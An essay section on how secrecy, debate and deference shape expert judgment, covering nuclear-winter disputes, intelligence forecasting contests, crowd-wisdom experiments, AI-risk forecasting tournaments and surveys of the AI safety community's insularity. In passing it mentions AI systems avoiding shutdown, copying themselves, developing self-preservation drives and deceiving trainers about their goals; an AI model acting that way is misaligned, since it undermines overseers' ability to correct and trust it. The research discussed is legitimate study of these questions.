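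Climate scientists largely agree that severe cooling would follow if enough soot from a nuclear war reached the upper atmosphere, but scientists still disagree about how much would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed a place with too little to burn. In 2025 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found large uncertainties at almost every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food.

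### Why some criticism worked

The lasting corrections began with data available to outsiders. Climate modellers could estimate the smoke from a nuclear war using published figures on fuel and fires, and critics of antiballistic missile systems could use the force numbers that the Pentagon gave to Congress. Herman Kahn's critics had no comparable figures on how people would behave after a nuclear war, so neither side could show that the other was mistaken on this question.

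The critics also had the expertise to do rival calculations, but many had learned the subject inside government. Bethe, Panofsky and Garwin had spent years as official advisers, and Turco worked for a defence contractor when he helped write TTAPS. Open scrutiny of Safeguard therefore relied on knowledge that people had gained through classified analysis and could use in public once they were free to speak. A field would have few such critics if its insiders could not leave, or could not talk after leaving.

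Criticism was harder to ignore in a forum that could demand answers. Senators asked Packard and Foster for names and documents, and a 1985 law required the Pentagon to report to Congress on nuclear winter. Newman's review put no such pressure on Kahn, and *Scientific American* gave him no space to reply. But an obligation to answer is weaker than Longino's requirement of uptake. The Senate heard the case against Safeguard and still approved the system, and the Pentagon concluded in its nuclear winter report that it had no reason to change its strategy.

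Doty wanted Congress to improve on the hearings of 1969 by hiring a small, balanced panel of technical consultants for each two-year session. The consultants would question witnesses, require written answers and advise the committee, and they would agree to stay out of the public debate. His plan depended on choosing them early, because by 1969, he wrote, none of the experts on missile defence was neutral.

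## Experiments and forecasting contests on secrecy and debate

Forecasting contests and laboratory experiments come closer to testing how secrecy and debate affect judgment than historical cases like the missile gap, which nobody can rerun with the files open to everyone. Researchers can ask the same questions of people who have read different things, or heard from different people, and compare their answers with the truth.

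### Forecasters with and without secret files

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the American intelligence agencies, began a tournament to improve forecasts of world events. It selected five university and industry programmes to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams. Meanwhile, analysts with security clearances were using the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified website where they traded shares in possible events. A share pays out if the event happens, so its price serves as the group's estimate of the probability.

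The claim that the superforecasters beat these analysts by 30 per cent is widely repeated, but accounts of the result differ. The figure became public in November 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, to whom it had been leaked, wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. NPR repeated it the following April, and The Washington Times (2014) passed on NPR's version. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an account in which the project as a whole beat the classified market by 25 or 30 per cent. A market that combines many analysts' views should be harder to beat than the average analyst.

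The percentages appear to refer to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.3², or 0.09. One who gave it 75 per cent scores 0.0625, about 30 per cent lower, so the famous advantage could be as small as the difference between saying 70 and saying 75.

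Goldstein and colleagues later wrote up a proper comparison of the classified market with some twenty ways of combining the project's forecasts on 139 questions. Their data ran from August 2013 to May 2014, so, as Tim Oliver pointed out on the EA Forum, they can't have been the source for a column printed in November 2013. The best method had a Brier score about 35 per cent lower than the market's. It used the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with good records, and moved the combined figure towards 0 or 100 per cent. The last step corrects for averages being too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. If two people start from even odds, and entirely separate evidence leads each of them to 70 per cent, their evidence together justifies about 84 per cent, but their average forecast is still 70.

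The advantage disappeared when both sides used the same method. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of this literature, notes that the project's own prediction market, whose volunteers read the newspapers, did about as well as the classified market, whose analysts could read secret files. The average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Most of the 35 per cent advantage therefore seems to have come from the formula.

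Even this draw is hard to interpret. A commenter who had co-written a white paper on forecasting replied to the review that analysts chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. A classified market also has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. And the tournament needed questions that would have public answers fairly soon. That would have excluded questions like how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had in 1960, which a satellite photograph can help answer better than any method of averaging forecasts.

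The review at first wrongly described the winning method as the work of superforecasters, as Mellers and colleagues had in a 2017 article. Oliver objected that the formula had drawn on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. One of the reviewers defended the claim for two days, then began to revise it. On 14 March 2022, eight days after the review appeared, the reviewer reported that the company Good Judgment had confirmed the objection. The reviewers now knew of no study that compared superforecasters alone with the classified market. Open scrutiny had corrected a data error that had survived in the academic literature for five years, but it could not settle how well the analysts had performed, because much of the information about their market is still classified.

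Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the classified market with ordinary intelligence reports. Such reports usually say that something is "likely" without giving a number, so five outside analysts stated their own forecasts, read the reports, and then estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found that the analysts whose own forecasts were best also produced the best estimates from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, so the study may have measured the analysts' skill more than the reports' accuracy. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the five analysts more accurate, which is the study's most interesting result for secrecy.

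People may nevertheless trust secret reports more than public ones. The white paper cites experiments by Travers and colleagues in which people gave information more weight and thought it was better when they believed it was secret. The American staff officers who misjudged Japan in November 1941 seem to have been similarly reassured by their files.

Intelligence agencies could measure how much their secrets help by scoring their own forecasts, but Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reported that the agencies do not do this systematically. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how the agencies sponsored two systems for pooling forecasts between 2010 and 2020 and then struggled to bring either into regular use. An experiment that gave secret files to a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters would show how much the secrets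 help much better than any of these comparisons.

### Seeing other people's answers

RAND and a forum differ both in access to evidence and in what happens when people see each other's conclusions. Two well-known experiments appear to have conflicting results on the second point.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. On two questions they saw none of the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

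Students who saw others' answers moved towards each other and became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Answers can converge without reducing the group's error because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the true answer is 120 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors average about 967 and the variance is about 867, which also gives 100. If all three then adopt the average, each member's squared error falls to 100 and the variance falls to zero, so the group's squared error is still 100.

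An outsider who consults this group is now worse off, even though all three members have moved closer to 120. Their first guesses ranged from 80 to 150, which showed her that the truth could lie anywhere in between. Now all three tell her 110, and they sound surer than before.

Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. The typical first guess was too low on all six questions, while a few enormous guesses made the displayed average too high. After seeing it, most students raised their guesses and so got closer to the truth, more or less by luck.

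Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put people into online groups of 40 and varied how they were connected. Participants looked at pictures and estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then revised their answer twice. Before each revision, people in 26 groups saw the average answer of those they were connected to. In 13 of these groups, each person had four connections. In the other 13, one person was connected to all 39 others, who were connected only to that person. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

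In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, or about 11 per cent, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups it hardly changed. The average improved because people whose first answers were good tended to revise them less than people whose first answers were bad, which moved the average towards the more accurate answers.

In the star-shaped networks, the result depended on the central person's first answer. If it lay on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but otherwise the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. In a typical first revision, people moved about 37 per cent of the way towards the answers they saw. If all 40 people in a star do this, the central person's first answer makes up about 38 per cent of the new average, up from 2.5 per cent. Putting whoever did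 best last time at the centre would not have helped much, because accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another.

The Zurich groups were also equal networks, since everyone saw the same information, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. An improvement of 11 per cent may be too small to show up reliably in groups of twelve. Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that a network's effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network's shape. A follow-up on financial forecasts did not reproduce the gain in the accuracy of the group's average, though individuals still became more accurate.

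Becker and Centola later found that groups of people with similar politics also grew more accurate on politically charged factual questions. The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* summarises the result. In Nguyen's terms, these groups were closer to bubbles than to echo chambers, because the experiment did not test whether members would believe an outsider.

A forum where everyone reads the same few famous members first resembles the star network more than the equal one, and so does an institute with a dominant director. But participants in these experiments exchanged only numbers, about questions with known answers, while people who argue about AI also exchange reasons.

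### The persuasion tournament

To test whether reasons make a difference to forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, forecast disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

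Neither group had persuaded the other much by the end of the contest. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

As an explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussion, split among dozens of questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted to the opposite problem. He had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could see recent AI progress as hype, and he was not ready to argue with them.

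### Eleven against eleven

The institute answered these critics with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, and the concerned side had eleven AI safety and general researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met opponents in video calls where each had to summarise the other's view.

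The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean risk, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
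| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, the median estimate rose while the mean fell.

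The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

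The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points on average.

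A consistent forecaster can't expect even a good question to move her estimate far in a particular direction. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and the chance of a certain piece of good news at 20 per cent. The news would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7. The average, weighted by probability, is (0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7), or 25 per cent, the same as her current estimate.

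Each side also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants would most likely treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Such deference is sensible for one person, but if everyone waits for everyone else, it produces the cascades described earlier.

Scientists in other adversarial collaborations do not often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

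In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens humanity, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after. The median estimate of the risk, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but that is too few people to mean much. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may want to agree with him. The survey still suggests that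 an hour's argument has more effect on people who have not already taken a side. Their confidence also rose, as it did among the students in Zurich, but this does not show that either group was right.

### What a persistent disagreement shows

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The participants in 2023 did go on disagreeing, so they must have started from different assumptions or reasoned imperfectly. The theorem does not show whose assumptions were worse, and both sides could be wrong if the true figure were, for example, 3 per cent or 60 per cent.

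Waiting will not quickly settle which group is right. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent and the concerned group 80 per cent. That result would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

Short-term forecasts can be scored sooner, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

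| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results all reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and by 2023 the two sides of the adversarial collaboration agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century.

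Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been too optimistic about green technology. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they saw, so their track records are very little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction.

### From short questions to unprecedented ones

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically stayed open for less than two years, with an average of 214 days in one large contest. They made many forecasts, saw the results, and could correct their habits, but someone who forecasts human extinction cannot practice this way.

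Some habits that succeed on short questions may also mislead on long ones. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that predicted no change, because most of the slow-moving quantities kept moving slowly and most of the unlikely events did not happen. A person who always assumes that the world will stay much the same will have an excellent record until something large changes. The sceptics made the same assumption about AI, so a good short-term record cannot be independent evidence for it.

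The skill might still partly carry over. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some people regard every event as unique, and they showed that training, better scales and better statistics can improve forecasts of one-off political events. Someone who avoids wishful thinking about an election may also avoid it about AI. However, checking very small probabilities takes a very large number of cases. A forecaster who says 0.1 per cent would need about 300 independent questions, with none of the events happening, before the record counted against a figure of 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level. No such record is possible for humanity's first superhuman machine, which can arrive only once.

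Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed experts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Across all the questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

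By June 2026, experts and superforecasters no longer differed much about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panellists expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had expected AI to win Olympiad gold five years later than experts did. The questions and participants were different, but three years of watching AI improve may have done more than months of argument to bring the groups' forecasts closer.

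Outsiders also found a mistake in the panel's first report. The report had offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and *A major flaw*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised how the question was framed. The more basic problem was that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but the institute presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress could still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. A forum user called titotal explained the error in detail and discussed it with the institute. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then revised both the report and that post.

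## Observation and surveys of the AI risk community

A user of the EA Forum found the mistake in the expert panel's first report, so people there do check published work. But the third premise of the argument from openness is that people with relevant and independent knowledge inspect the arguments. Many diligent readers would not satisfy this premise if they had all learned about AI risk from the same books. Researchers have looked for independent readers by describing the community's habits, counting co-authorships, and asking AI experts what they know.

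### How the field recruits and teaches

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying the AI risk community in 2022. They started with the FTX Future Fund, Ahmed explained on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. The fund belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and paid for much work on AI risk until his company went bankrupt in November 2022. Their article, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", came out in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024.

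An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces what it regards as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues looked for these habits in four areas, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists as forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that the four reinforce one another. Forecasts of danger make the research seem urgent, prizes attract people to it, and new students read the results on the forums. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. She ends up at an AI company, where she reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time, and she might never meet a competent person who rejects the community's premises.

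Ahmed and her colleagues give a plausible account of the AI safety community, but much of it would also fit particle physics, where students read the standard textbooks, go to a summer school and join a laboratory full of people who did the same. The researchers chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, and what they describe could be either a bubble or ordinary specialisation.

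In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed together with Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue that contained the article. Ahmed said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She gave no figures for how often this happened. It would matter if it were common, because readers cannot allow for a shared funder they don't know about.

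Burrell said that the issue's authors had peer-reviewed each other's papers. Metcalf called the process "supportive" and explained that reviewers elsewhere had often found such work too negative about the computing community. That reason is understandable, but the arrangement meant that people with a similar outlook did much of the checking. A study of a closed group should have had at least one referee from that group.

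Somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, and three comments followed. One reader had trouble finding the main point, the poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody answered the charge of insularity. Members of an echo chamber would probably have attacked the authors' motives, so this indifference looks more like a bubble. But this is only one thread, and most academic papers get no comments at all.

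### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers in AI ethics study the harms of existing systems, such as bias in software that screens job applicants. Many of them know a lot about AI and reject the assumptions of people who worry about extinction, so they are obvious candidates for the independent critics that the third premise requires. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) measured how often the two groups work together.

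The researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field, which was 83.1 per cent. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent join two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields counts against each group but only once in the total. All three figures fit a network in which about 47 of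 every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 of every 100 links would have crossed.

Cross-links are therefore about a third as common as they would be by chance. But researchers in every field choose co-authors who work on the same problems, so AI ethics is a better comparison than chance. Safety researchers have a slightly higher share of links within their own field, but they are also the larger group, so their share would be higher by chance (about 38 per cent, against 29 for ethics). Each field's share is a little over halfway between its chance figure and complete separation, so the two fields are about equally inward-looking.

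Some of the paper's more dramatic results, which make the connection between the fields look fragile, are also less striking when compared with networks in which the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled at random. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, compared with 52.9 per cent in the shuffled networks. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates the paths through this top group in both the real and shuffled networks. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of authors in different fields, 16.9 per cent of whom can reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels, which indicates a real but moderate separation.

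The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is also blurred. Just over half of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. A simple definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce the harms of AI would include most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argued that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and their organisations think and talk about their field. A different choice of keywords could change the homophily figure considerably.

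Researchers can closely examine and criticise each other's arguments without co-authoring papers, as Blackett and Wohlstetter did. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, and they left out preprints and forums, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Ordinary specialisation would produce similar figures, and the figures do not show whether ethics researchers read safety papers.

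*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the subject matter of 3,550 papers from the two fields. It finds large differences but also shared concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. It warns that when the fields ignore each other, each can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. Repeated rediscovery would be good evidence of a bubble, because specialists normally find out when a neighbouring field has already solved their problem.

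They took the ethics papers from two specialist conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so for safety they used earlier reviews and a list of organisations and individuals. An outsider with an objection to AI ethics can submit it to a conference whose referees have to read it, while one with an objection to AI safety can send it to a general conference or post it on a forum, where nobody has to read it.

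### What AI experts know about the arguments

Machine-learning researchers can't usefully criticise arguments they have never come across. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew ideas from AI safety and from their own subject. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

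| Idea | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue human values) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seek the same means, such as survival) | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
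| Markov random fields (a way to model many linked variables) | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the case that AI could be catastrophic, so this is a serious gap in the third premise. The abstract exaggerates the gap. It states that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea, but 21 per cent was the share who knew it well or fairly well. The last two rows show that around two-fifths of these experts were just as unfamiliar with standard ideas in machine learning, so at least part of the gap comes from ordinary specialisation.

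People can also judge an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is one of the main predictions of instrumental convergence.

Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and opinions hardly changed whether the text was a vivid warning about superhuman AI or an ordinary news article. The experiment therefore does not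 support the theory, though with only 87 people left by that stage, it could have missed a small effect.

Only about one in ten of those invited took part in the survey. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample that included eight safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. The survey is therefore much better evidence about academics than about the safety community.

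Criticism of the field as insular often comes from people inside it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, nine thought it relied too much on abstract argument, and four complained of too little independent thought. These are minimum figures, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Several interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

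The complaints about insularity mostly describe a bubble. Interviewees wanted more contact with ethicists, universities and the social sciences. People who had learned to distrust outsiders would be unlikely to ask for that. Two interviewees pointed out that research posted only on LessWrong or a similar forum usually gets less peer review. Holly Elmore suspected that some members had deliberately kept to themselves because they did not want "dumb" people involved. That would be closer to an echo chamber, but this is one person's impression.

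Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive. They withheld findings because they feared helping companies build more powerful AI. Such secrecy keeps findings out of debate in an otherwise open field, much as classification did at RAND, but without the hostile officers who tested RAND's results.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts about AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers at leading companies regularly discussed this possibility with colleagues, encouraged by their superiors, while academics were systematically sceptical of it. Each group might hear mostly from people who agree with it. Or the company researchers might know more because they use the newest systems every day, in which case the academics are independent but poorly informed. The third premise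 requires people who are both independent and well informed.

### Shared sources, votes and money

The EA Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asked people to say where their forecasts came from and invited them to take a survey. *Deference on AI timelines* reports the answers of the 91 forum users who took it in October 2022. They named the three people they deferred to most, in order. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had written a report on when transformative AI might arrive. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

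The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also counted the three as one cluster. Someone who defers to all three may believe she has consulted three experts when she has mostly heard one view. The survey measures deference directly, but the respondents volunteered, and people like to say that they think for themselves. One expert interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* suspected that many people defer without realising it.

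Even moderate deference can make opinions strongly correlated. Suppose that each of a thousand people forecasts a date by giving a weight of one third to the same expert's estimate and two thirds to her own independent judgement. If all the errors have the same variance σ², the variance of each forecast's error is

(1/9)σ² + (4/9)σ² = (5/9)σ².

Any two forecasts share only the expert's part, so their covariance is σ²/9 and their correlation is 1/5. By the earlier formula, the thousand forecasts contain about as much information as five independent forecasts of the same accuracy. If everyone gives the expert a weight of one half, the correlation rises to 1/2 and the thousand forecasts contain only about as much information as two independent ones.

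Deferring still makes sense for each person, because it reduces the variance of her error from σ² to (5/9)σ². But it does harm when other people treat her forecast as independent. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, another EA Forum post, stated probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, "to avoid deference cascades". If everyone did this, readers could combine the independent evidence and then defer to it themselves.

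Weighted votes could also make opinions correlated. Suppose a long-standing member's vote counts for six and a newcomer's for one. If ten newcomers vote for an objection and two long-standing members vote against it, its score is −2, and it appears near the bottom of the page. Later readers may not see it and will form their opinions from the comments above it. They then make similar mistakes because they have read the same selection, even if none of them defers to anyone. If the two members are right to reject the objection, the votes save readers time.

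None of these studies measured the size of this effect on LessWrong. The site could measure it by showing half of its readers comments in random order and then comparing the two groups' opinions.

Some other filters are better documented. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, where new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, even if they work on AI alignment professionally. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of interviews with people around the Bay Area's AI safety scene, includes a writer who thinks in parables and free association. He adds citations and explicit arguments before posting on LessWrong because he expects readers to dismiss his ideas otherwise. Scientific papers need the same support to be published, so this standard looks more like ordinary professional practice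 than a sign of an echo chamber.

Transformer also reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder too, which shows that it will pay for at least some criticism of the field it supports. It also paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Much of the research about the community is funded from within it. The fellowship behind Field's survey trains AI safety researchers, as does MATS, the programme that paid for the 25 interviews. Roytburg and Miller had no outside funding.

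The size of the grants is documented, but the claim that they change researchers' conclusions is an allegation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, research into how neural networks compute their answers, on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks knows the field well, but this is his opinion, and researchers could have chosen the topic because they found it promising.

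Funding can make a field look more united than it is without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether AI is an existential risk, and that a foundation funds 40 per cent of those who think it is and 10 per cent of those who don't. It will support 20 researchers on one side and five on the other, so 80 per cent of the people with the time to write about the subject will think AI is an existential risk. Researchers could test whether grants also change opinions by comparing the views of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

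### Dissent from inside and outside

People who worry about AI disagree a great deal. Seven of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four did not. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two rejected it. Three opposed calls for a pause in AI development, and one supported them.

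*Why They Disagree* (2025), a statistical analysis of opposing arguments, found that forecasts and causal models made up 39 per cent of the premises but accounted for 62 per cent of the differences over existential risk. Facts also made up 39 per cent of the premises but accounted for only 19 per cent of the differences. Critics who know more facts would therefore resolve little of the disagreement. The debate most needs people with different causal models, but the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* all accepted to some extent that AI is an existential risk.

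The community has also paid people to criticise it. Jennifer Lin's review of the timelines report by Cotra, the person forum users most often deferred to, won one of the top prizes in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. One first prize went to three writers on economics who argued that low real interest rates were evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI. Another went to Quintin Pope, who disputed a common analogy between AI training and human evolution. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI deceives its trainers about its goals, at under 1 per cent by default.

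The contests paid well for arguments against the funder's own beliefs, which an echo chamber would be unlikely to do. They are therefore good evidence that this funder did not dismiss critics because they disagreed. They are weaker evidence that the critics were independent, because entrants had to hear about the contest and answer the organisers' questions, which favours people who already read the forums. An engineer who thinks the whole subject is absurd would probably not spend a month on an essay about it. Awarding a prize also doesn't show that the judges changed their probabilities or their grants.

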